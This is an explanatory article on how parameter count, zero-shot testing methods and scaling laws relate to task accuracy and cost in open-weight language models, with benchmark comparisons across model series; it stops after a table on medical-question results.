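# Model Size, Zero-Shot Performance and Cost in Open Language Models

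## Size, zero-shot testing and open weights

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text. A model's size is its number of parameters. Companies also sell the use of models by the token.

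An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or "weights", anyone can download and run. Users can host such a model on their own machines and train it further, according to *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* by Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models. Size is also easier to study in open models, because their developers publish it. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) compared their open model with the GPT-3 models that OpenAI sold access to, but had to rely on outside estimates of the GPT-3 models' sizes.

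Open-weight models now range from under one billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The larger ones usually do better on tasks given without worked examples, but they cost more to run. Both the gain and the cost vary widely from task to task.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model from Alibaba's Qwen team, is dense. Its model card lists 27 billion parameters in 64 layers.

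A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a routing component picks a few of them to process the token. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, according to the model card, *Kimi K3*. Each token goes to 16 of 896 experts, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. That is under 2% of the experts, but nearly 4% of all parameters are active because every token also passes through some shared parts of the network.

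Such a model therefore has two sizes, its total parameters (all those stored) and its active parameters (those used for any one token). Some developers put both in the name. Alibaba Cloud explains that Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion total parameters and 17 billion active ones. Total parameters mostly determine how much memory the model needs, and active parameters how much computing each token takes.

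Even these counts can be incomplete. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, describes its V4.1 Flash as a 552-billion-parameter model with 8 billion active for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a set of notes for running the model in the vLLM serving software, lists another 196 billion parameters of lookup memory. Including them would make the model about a third larger.

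### Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuning

Two small tasks will serve as examples. The first is to judge the mood of a sentence, for which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, suggests the wording "please tell me if this sentence describes something happy or something sad". The second is to add 48 and 76.

In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains only the instruction and the test item, and the model has not been trained on that task's data. In a few-shot test, the prompt first gives a handful of worked examples, such as sentences labelled with their moods or sums like 12 + 35 = 47. Neither test changes the model's parameters, whereas fine-tuning produces a different model by continuing to train them on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands according to Brown and colleagues.

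Worked examples help partly because they show what kind of answer the tester wants. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 71.2% few-shot on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, and from 14.4% to 41.5% on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions. GPT-3 had the same stored knowledge both times, so much of its low zero-shot score on WebQuestions was due to the form of the question and answer. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that zero-shot tests can be "unfairly hard" for this reason. Developers have since dealt with much of the problem by training models to follow instructions.

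### Two ways to score an answer

Under the first method the model writes nothing. The tester takes a fixed list of possible answers, attaches each to the prompt in turn, and reads off its probability. Suppose the sentence is "The train left without us", and the model gives "sad" a probability of 0.03 as the next word and "happy" 0.01. Both are low, since most of the probability goes to other ways of continuing the text, but "sad" is higher and counts as the model's answer. For an answer of several tokens, the score is a sum of logarithms:

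score(a) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | x, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of the answer. Every extra token lowers the sum, so it is biased toward short answers. Testers usually correct for this by dividing the sum by the answer's length. Another correction subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question, so that a phrase isn't chosen just because it is common.

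Tests also differ in how they present the answer options. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes cloze scoring from lettered scoring. In cloze scoring, the prompt holds only the question, and the tester scores each answer text separately. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and so on, and the tester compares the probabilities of the letters. Only lettered scores can depend on the order of the options.

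*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports zero-shot results for both cloze and lettered scoring on school science questions, nearly all with four options. On the easier set, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% with cloze scoring but only 26.5% with lettered scoring, about the same as guessing, because it could not handle the lettered format. On the harder set, Mistral-7B, a newer model with about a third as many parameters, scored higher with lettered scoring (72.4%) than with cloze scoring (50.1%).

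More recent work ties the effect to model size. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared test formats by how well their scores tracked a model's progress in training, exceeded chance and ranked models consistently. With 13 models of 2 billion parameters, trained on Finnish or Norwegian text, cloze scoring won 76% of its comparisons with other formats and lettered scoring won 20%. With three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. The researchers call the shift suggestive, and three models is a small sample. If the shift holds, a lettered test will overstate the benefit of extra parameters among small models, because part of the gap in scores reflects only skill with the format.

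The second method grades the text that the model generates. For the sum, the tester checks whether the model's answer is 124. Arithmetic is easy to grade this way, but in other tasks the same answer can take many forms. Biderman and colleagues regard this as the central problem of testing language models, because the best tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models themselves. Testers work around the problem by using rules to extract the final answer, or a second model to compare the answer with a reference. A correct answer in the wrong format usually counts as an error.

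Access to a model's probabilities often determines how testers score it. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a zero-shot test of advanced mathematics, ranked open models by answer probability and closed models by generated text, because closed models do not expose their probabilities. Any comparison between an open and a closed model on that test therefore uses scores produced by different methods.

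### Chance level

A model that guesses on the mood task will be right half the time. On a four-option test it will get a quarter right, on a ten-option test a tenth, and on a sum with no options almost none. Raw accuracies from different tests therefore do not compare directly. A common remedy rescales the score so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1:

rescaled score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

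An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20 on the two-way mood task, 0.47 with four options and 0.56 with ten.

Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, show that raw scores can be misleading. Their best untuned model averaged 44.2% on one suite of tasks, where chance was 32.9%, and 42.4% on another, where chance was 41.7%. The two scores are similar, but on the second suite the model barely did better than guessing.

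Chance is also not always the right baseline. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), models can often pick the correct answer in popular multiple-choice tests from the options alone. A score above chance on such a test may come partly from clues in the wording of the options.

Newer tests mostly avoid the issue. None of the nine tests in version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' main index is multiple choice, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. They require free-form answers, working code or finished office work.

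### Base models, tuned models and thinking tokens

A base model is trained only to predict the next token of text. If asked to judge the mood of a sentence, it may reply with more sentences to judge, because such an instruction is likely to appear in a worksheet that lists several. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions. Developers sometimes publish both, so two models of the same size can behave very differently on a zero-shot prompt. For example, DeepSeek offers V4-Flash-Base and V4-Flash as separate downloads, each with 284 billion total and 13 billion active parameters.

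Many tuned models also write thinking tokens to work through a problem before answering. For 48 + 76, a model might add the units, carry the one and add the tens. Qwen3.8-27B does this by default, though users can turn thinking off or set how much the model does. Artificial Analysis lists the model four times, at three levels of thinking and with none, and gives it a different score each time, so a score quoted for "a 27-billion-parameter model" means little without the thinking setting.

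Today's zero-shot scores usually come from tuned models, because these can take a plain instruction and write a usable answer. Artificial Analysis gives this as its reason for testing with instructions and no examples. Base models need worked examples to show them the task. In the comparison by Qian and colleagues, five examples beat none in 70% of pairings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that testers generally score base models by probability.

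After this change, the term "zero-shot" still reliably describes the prompt but gives less information about the training. A tuned model has been trained on many tasks, and some may resemble the test or even be the test. Wang and colleagues found three of their test datasets in their tuning data, which they could detect only because that data was public. Outsiders cannot check this for most current models.

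### What counts as large

In April 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B, from the research group EleutherAI, was to its developers' knowledge the largest dense language model with freely available parameters. The next largest that Black and colleagues listed had 13 billion parameters, and several had under 7 billion. Closed models had already passed 500 billion. The researchers left open mixture-of-experts models out of their comparison because none performed as well as a dense model with 10 billion parameters.

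By November 2026 a model of that size was small. Artificial Analysis classes open models of 4 to 40 billion parameters as "small" and covers those of 40 to 150 billion in *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*. Its *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* covers everything above that. The largest model there is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3 with the same parameter counts.

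| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Class in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) | 20 billion | 20 billion | would be small |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | small |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128 billion | 128 billion | medium |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion | 6 billion | large |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | large |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | large |

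Since GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest open model has grown 140-fold in total parameters and about fivefold in active parameters, the ones used for each token. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. The "medium" Mistral model, which is dense, uses more parameters per token than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the "large" Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses fewer than GPT-NeoX-20B.

### Two questions about size

The clearest evidence for the effect of adding parameters comes from a size series, a set of models of different sizes that one developer has trained in much the same way. GPT-3 was a series of eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Two models from one developer do not always form a series. GPT-NeoX-20B and its 6-billion-parameter predecessor, GPT-J, shared training data and most of their design, but they differed in code, in how they split text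 into tokens and in how much text they trained on. Black and colleagues warned against treating them as one model at two scales.

Within a series, researchers track the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from the model's size and the amount of training data. These formulas fit well over a wide range. But loss measures only prediction, and a user cares whether the model identifies the right mood or gets the sum right.

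The second question is when the gain is worth paying for. The relevant price is the cost per task, which is the cost of one attempt, counting every token the model reads and writes, including thinking tokens. Developers can reduce the memory a model needs through quantization, which stores parameters with fewer bits. For example, DeepSeek stores the experts in the tuned V4-Flash in a 4-bit format and most other parameters in 8 bits.

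Whether to pay more also depends on what a mistake costs. The break-even error cost is the cost of a mistake above which the dearer, more accurate model is the cheaper choice overall:

break-even error cost = extra cost per task / reduction in error rate

If the larger model costs two cents more per task and makes four fewer mistakes in every hundred, it saves money only when a mistake costs more than 50 cents. The smaller model is probably the better buy for labelling film reviews, but a wrong sum on an invoice can easily cost more than that.

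## How lower prediction error turns into task accuracy

Adding parameters lowers a model's loss smoothly, but the effect on accuracy varies by task. As loss falls, accuracy may climb steadily on one task, while on another it stays at chance and then rises sharply.

The loss on a single token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At an average loss of 2, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about e^−2, or 14%.

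### The Hoffmann formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
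- E = 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the unpredictability of language itself.
- A = 406.4 and B = 410.7 set how much a model loses by having limited parameters and limited text.
- The exponents set how fast those two losses shrink. Ten times more parameters divide the size term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2.

Consider three models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens:

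| Parameters | E | Size term | Data term | Fitted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.69 | 0.183 | 0.084 | 1.96 |
| 70 billion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.084 | 1.86 |
| 700 billion | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.084 | 1.81 |

Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.10, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 14.1% to 15.6%. The next tenfold increase gains less than half as much. This example extrapolates the formula far beyond the data used to fit it, since the longest training run in the fit used a thirtieth as much text.

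### What later fits changed

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know how to divide a training budget between parameters and text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a bigger model sees less text. Two of their methods pointed to about 20 tokens per parameter, but the fitted formula implied about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the coloured dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as the Hoffmann team confirmed. The refit implies about 20 tokens per parameter:

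L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

For the example above, the refit gives a loss of 2.03 at 7 billion parameters and 1.93 at 70 billion. The benefit of size is still 0.10, but the data term falls from 0.084 to 0.032, so under the refit more text can lower the loss by much less.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in the 2022 Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from counts calculated from the models' published dimensions. Refitting with the calculated counts barely changed the constants or the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. That ratio minimises loss only for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers now train small models far beyond it because small models are cheap to run.

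Forecasts far beyond the data are less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula to four published sets of training runs in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. At larger scales, the resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

*Meta Models* (2026) tested this directly on Delphi, an open series of models trained to study scaling. It fitted a Hoffmann-type law to 81 small Delphi runs and checked it on seven larger ones, the largest with 333 times the compute of any run in the fit. The average error was 0.149 nats, more than the whole gain from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters in the example. The Delphi team's own advance forecast was off by only 0.018 nats, so the error came from the fit rather than the models.

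Forecasts can also be accurate for the largest models. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) forecast the final loss of a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion total and 80 billion active parameters to within 0.3%. They combined Microsoft's law, which depends only on training compute, with the shape of the loss curves of much smaller models and the first three of the large model's 95 checkpoints (copies saved during training). The floor in Microsoft's law is 0.696, against 1.69 in the Hoffmann formula, but the two aren't directly comparable because the teams measured loss on different text.

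### Why accuracy curves differ

The probability that a model writes a particular answer is e^−ℓ, where ℓ is its total loss on the tokens of that answer. Those tokens contribute almost nothing to the average loss over all text, so a fall of 0.10 in the average could come mostly from better predictions of computer code and leave accuracy on a history test unchanged. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du, Zeng and colleagues, notes that losses vary from document to document.

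Multiple-choice scoring adds a further distortion because it records only which option is the most probable. Suppose the right option rises from 0.20 to 0.24 to 0.28 across three models while the best wrong option stays at 0.25. Each model predicts better than the last, but the scores are 0, 0 and 1. Over many questions of varied difficulty, answers switch from wrong to right at different points, so accuracy follows a gradual S-shaped curve. If the questions are similar in difficulty, many answers switch together and the curve is steep.

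The curve also has a floor at chance and a ceiling of 100%, or less if some questions are ambiguous or the answer key has mistakes. Near either end, a given fall in loss changes the score very little. A common way to predict a task score is therefore to fit an S-shaped logistic curve between these limits.

Tasks with several steps produce the sharpest curves. Suppose a task needs k steps in a row, the model gets each step right with probability p provided that the earlier ones were right, and one mistake spoils the result. The chance of success is p for the first step, p × p for the first two, and for all k steps:

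accuracy = p × p × … × p = p^k

| Chance of getting one step right | 5 steps | 20 steps | 20 steps, four answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 26% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 34% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 52% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 86% |

The last column assumes that a model picks one of the four options at random after making a mistake. On the 20-step task, raising accuracy per step from 80% to 90% increases the chance of getting every step right by 11 points, while raising it from 95% to 99% increases that chance by 46 points. When the error rate per step, e, is small, the chance of getting all k steps right is close to exp(−ke), so success becomes likely only once e falls below about 1/k. If each step is a single token, going from 95% to 99% lowers the loss on those tokens by only 0.04 nats per token.

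Real tasks violate the assumptions behind p^k because steps differ in difficulty and models can correct their mistakes. If a model with 95% accuracy per step corrects half of its errors, its effective accuracy per step is 97.5%, and its score over 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Scores on such tasks stay near chance across a wide range of model sizes and then climb, so the climb cannot be predicted from the scores of small models.

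*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) confirms this pattern in the Delphi models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Every model trained with less than 10^22 operations scored between 0.5% and 2%, although their training compute differed more than 300-fold. The largest model, with 25 billion parameters and 10^23 operations, scored 25.9%. The weaker part of the 2022 account is its reliance on size. Du and colleagues point out that LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, after training on more and better-filtered text.

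Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from the choice of metric. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a nearly right answer, so it turns a gradual improvement per token into a sudden one per answer. The p^k table shows that this can happen. The Delphi results also support the idea that abilities build up gradually, even in small models, whose improvement the plain test was too hard to show. When van Adrichem and colleagues showed the models a worked solution with half of its words hidden, every model from 9 × 10^18 operations upward scored above 7%, and accuracy rose smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model.

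A smoother metric does not always reflect how useful a model is to the user, though. Someone who needs a correct invoice total can't use a nearly correct one, so for that person the jump in accuracy is a real improvement.

Du and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric explains all the sudden jumps in scores. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved copies throughout training, and scored them on 12 tasks. They also trained 28 smaller models. When they plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curves. On eight tasks, including TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (GSM8K, MMLU and their Chinese counterparts), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed.

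When Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with smooth measures, such as the probability given to the correct option, the threshold remained on the two exam tests. This is good evidence that the choice of metric alone doesn't explain the threshold. Trouble with the test format could produce a similar plateau, as it did when GPT-NeoX-20B scored near chance on lettered science questions. But scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, and Du and colleagues suspect that the tests behave differently because they differ in difficulty.

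The figure of 2.2 applies only to that experiment because it depends on the experiment's text and tokenizer. All four tasks with a threshold were few-shot tests of base models, so the result may differ for a tuned model given a plain instruction.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) supports their broader finding that loss is a better guide than size. It reports that models with equal loss have similar abilities even when their designs differ, as long as the mix of training text is fixed. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models with identical loss differed substantially on tasks. Why some abilities have thresholds is still unsettled. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory by Gan, Ren and colleagues, lists the origin of emergence among the field's open challenges.

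### Predicting task scores

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and related each model's loss to its error rate. The relationship was regular enough to predict the average error of larger models over a group of tasks.

Scores on single tasks are much less regular, though averaging over tasks hides most of this. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in that study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). In the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or jumped.

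The 39% share comes from one set of small models, and some tasks without a trend might show one in larger models. Results also depend on the setup, and three of the ten tasks that also appear in a second study behaved differently there. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which used more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues also found that the text used to measure loss can change which of two training sets appears better for a task.

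Other researchers leave loss out and predict scores directly from training compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law on several popular tasks, for models of up to 17 billion parameters with a fixed number of training tokens per parameter. Their direct forecasts beat those that first predict loss and then convert it to accuracy, because errors from the two stages add up. Bu and colleagues fitted a similar law to HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene. Both methods rely on models that already score above chance. HellaSwag meets this condition because scores on it rise from the start, as Du and colleagues also found.

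When small models all score near zero, their scores provide almost no information for an ordinary curve fit. In one example from van Adrichem and colleagues, a curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a maths competition, predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. Their method fits a single curve to scores with and without hints, then uses it to predict the score without hints. Using the same two models, its prediction was off by 3 points. On GSM8K, it predicted the largest Delphi model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points, using models with at most a thousandth of that model's compute, while the standard fit was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and tests, the method reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

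The method requires a worked solution to every problem, and the best GSM8K forecast also needed a stronger model to supply the hints, so the method is of little use for abilities that no model yet has. It is also sensitive to chance differences between training runs. When the forecasts used only the original run at most budgets, their average error on GSM8K rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

Most users cannot train their own series of models and have to work from released ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) did this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They found that a few underlying dimensions of ability account for most of the differences between public models' scores. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) took a related approach in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 7,000 model versions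 from 2022 to 2026. For each level of training compute, they estimated the score that the better models reach after tuning. At 10^24 operations, it was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

They then fitted the curves to older models and checked them on newer ones. The curves held up well on four of the six tests, but in maths, newer models could reach higher scores with the same compute. Curves like these go out of date wherever training methods are still improving, so a maths score predicted from size or compute is likely to be too low for a new model.

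### Ceilings that size cannot remove

A model can also run into a limit set by the task. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a "reliability ceiling" for every task:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

Here X is the prompt and Y is the reference answer. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the prompt, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. If the prompt fully determines the answer, R* is 1. Majumdar's main theorem follows from a basic fact of information theory: processing a signal cannot add information to it. A model computes its output from the prompt, so the output cannot contain more information about the reference answer than the prompt does, however large the model.

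Majumdar divides the shortfall below 1 into two parts. More context, such as a retrieved document or a clearer specification, can remove the first, but the second remains because it is a matter of taste or judgement. Arithmetic has no shortfall. More tests could close the shortfall in medical diagnosis, but nothing can close it in creative writing.

The theorem is sound, but its "reliability ceiling," R*, is not the highest accuracy a model can reach. Suppose a yes/no task has equally common answers, and experts given the same prompt choose the likelier answer 90% of the time. The prompt removes 53% of the uncertainty, so R* is 0.53, but a model that always gives the likelier answer is right 90% of the time. Two experts who label independently would agree on only 82% of cases, so a model can match one expert's labels more often than a second expert would.

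The gap can be even wider for open-ended tasks. If a thousand different summaries would satisfy the reader, R* measured against one reference summary is low, even though a model could satisfy the reader every time. Majumdar accepts this for computer code, where any program that passes the tests counts as correct.

The theory has a more serious problem with factual questions, because it treats missing world knowledge as context that the model never sees. A model stores facts in its parameters during training, and a larger model can store more of them. It can therefore answer a question such as who wrote a particular novel without finding the answer in the prompt. The ceiling does not show that size stops helping with factual recall. It applies where the question leaves the answer open, or where the answer depends on private or recent information that was not in the training data.

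Majumdar also argues that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a probability of at least ε of making the answer unacceptable, the chance that an answer of L tokens is acceptable is at most e^−εL. This is close to p^k: for 20 tokens at ε = 0.05, the bound is 37%, and the table gives 36%. The proof assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake, which is reasonable for a finished document but not for a model that corrects itself in its thinking tokens before it answers. In practice, ε can also fall as models grow, so it is not a fixed limit.

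Majumdar offers suggestive evidence for ceilings by comparing the best scores on public benchmarks with how close together the top five models score. The leading models score close together and well below full marks on most writing benchmarks, while the maths benchmarks with similarly close leaders have nearly perfect top scores. Ceilings would produce this pattern, but so would inconsistent graders or leading models that share weaknesses.

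The paper also proposes a different scaling law, in which only the larger of the size and data terms counts, so the scarcer resource determines the loss. In the example of 15 trillion tokens, the two terms are almost equal at 70 billion parameters. Under this law, growing to 700 billion parameters without more text would barely reduce the loss, whereas the Hoffmann formula gives a further fall of 0.05. The comparison is rough because Hoffmann and colleagues chose their constants for a sum of the two terms. Training models of several sizes on the same large amount of text would help show which law fits better.

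## How far larger open models do better across tasks

In zero-shot tests from 2026, larger open models ranged from doing no better than smaller ones to completing twice as many tasks. The gap depended on the task, the form of the question and whether the models came from the same developer.

### From GPT-3 to the first open series

Brown and colleagues gave all eight GPT-3 models the same zero-shot prompts. On HellaSwag, where chance is 25%, accuracy rose at every step, from 34% at 125 million parameters to 79% at 175 billion. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, it rose from 43% to 76%. Accuracy on two-digit addition stayed below 3% for models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, then rose to 15% at 13 billion and 77% at 175 billion.

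Open models reached these sizes in 2022. GPT-NeoX-20B beat a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta on 22 of 32 tests and lost on four. Meta then released OPT, a series of models covering the same range of sizes as GPT-3. OPT's average zero-shot score rose with size much as GPT-3's had, though the trend on individual tasks varied widely. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, along with several smaller versions. BigScience had compared candidate designs by their average score on 27 zero-shot tasks.

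In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a series of models in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It trained every size on the same text in the same order, so researchers could separate the effect of size from other factors more cleanly than with most later series.

### One series at several sizes

*OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Each task takes place on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. The tasks cover four skills: carrying out instructions, searching for information, adapting when circumstances change and handling unclear requests. An agent passes a task only if its actions match a reference list, with a language model judging any free text.

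The researchers ran four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 at a low thinking setting on 160 tasks for each skill in each of eleven languages, or 7,040 tasks per model. They left out models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, which did not reliably call tools.

| Qwen3.5 model | Active parameters | Execution | Search | Adaptability | Ambiguity | Average passed | English lead over other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
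| 27B (dense) | 27 billion | 21.4% | 30.6% | 12.7% | 7.6% | 18.1% | 10.4 points |
| 35B | 3 billion | 10.1% | 22.0% | 5.3% | 4.4% | 10.5% | 8.1 points |
| 122B | 10 billion | 9.3% | 30.1% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 12.9% | 7.5 points |
| 397B | 17 billion | 20.7% | 34.3% | 17.4% | 7.5% | 20.0% | 12.7 points |

Caciolai and colleagues describe the averages as rising steadily, from 10.5 to 12.9, 18.1 and 20.0%, but they had sorted the models by score. The smallest model by total parameters beats the next two. Active parameters fit the results better, with only the top two models out of order, by 1.9 points. The three mixture-of-experts models do improve steadily with total parameters, and the share of tasks passed nearly doubles between 35 billion and 397 billion.

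In the next generation, Qwen3.6, the model with more active parameters also did better. The dense 27B model passed 62.2% of the English tasks within three attempts, and the 35B model with 3 billion active parameters passed 56.6%. In the other ten languages, the figures were 50.2% and 38.2%.

The table also shows English's lead over the other languages growing in percentage points as scores rise. The 35B model's figures imply that it passed about 18% of tasks in English and 10% across the other languages, against 32% and 19% for the 397B model. The proportion barely changed, since both models passed a little over half as many tasks in other languages as in English. The 397B model passed only 9.2% of tasks in Hindi and 10.0% in Japanese, compared with 31.6% in English.

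Some of the language gap comes from the test itself, because a language model translated the tasks. The researchers traced the failures of one agent, Claude 4.7 Opus, and attributed 55% of its gap to the agent, 35% to faulty translations and 10% to the grader.

Open-ended requests, such as drafting a letter, have no answer key. For these, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, had a judge model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, compare each answer with one from a fixed reference model. The judge scores both answers from 0 to 10, and a formula turns the difference into a probability of winning:

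P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (model's score − reference's score)))

A lead of two points therefore counts as a 65% chance of winning. The researchers tested the Qwen3.5 series from 0.8 billion parameters upward. On most tests, including AlpacaEval's 805 requests and Arena-Hard's harder ones, results improved with each larger model up to 27 billion parameters, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

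The exceptions were MT-Bench and a translated version of Arena-Hard. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so its wide intervals could easily hide a real gain. The translated test has about 500 prompts per language, so a small sample is a less likely explanation there.

The judge agreed only weakly with human verdicts, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though the researchers scored only about 0.2 when they judged 200 cases themselves. Averages over hundreds of requests are more reliable. Ratings computed from the judge's verdicts differed from ratings based on human votes by 54 points on average, while the eight small models in a separate comparison spanned almost 750 points.

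Lushtaku and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5 models as judges, another zero-shot task. Agreement with people was 0.12 for the 9B model, 0.14 for the 27B and 0.15 for the 122B. Agreement rose with model size, but the intervals overlap heavily, and the gain is small compared with the gains in answering. Gains can also be modest on questions about images. On MMMU-Pro, where each question has ten options, Qwen3.5 4B scored 65% and the 9B model 69%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

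### Medical questions with and without answer options

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on 3,076 medical questions. The set combines 1,273 questions from the US licensing exam, 1,000 from Indian entrance exams, 303 clinical cases written for exam preparation (MedBullets) and 500 from PubMedQA. For each PubMedQA item, the model reads a research abstract and answers the study's question with yes, no or maybe.

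In two of the pairs, the larger model was closed and its size was unknown, so the researchers repeated the comparison, replacing those two with open models. The table shows the repeated comparison, with leads calculated from the published scores.

| Developer | Smaller model (total / active parameters) | Larger model (total / active parameters) | Larger model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS 20B (21 billion / 3.6 billion) | GPT-OSS 120B (117 billion / 5.1 billion) | 6.1 points |
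| DeepSeek | V4 Flash (284 billion / 13 billion) | V4 Pro (1.6 trillion / 49 billion) | 0.0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 9B (9 billion, dense) | Qwen 3.5 35B (35 billion / 3 billion) | 1.4 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion, dense) | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion / 17 billion) | 18.7 |
| Mistral | Ministral 8B (8 billion, dense) | Mistral Large 3 (675 billion / 41 billion) | 10.4 |
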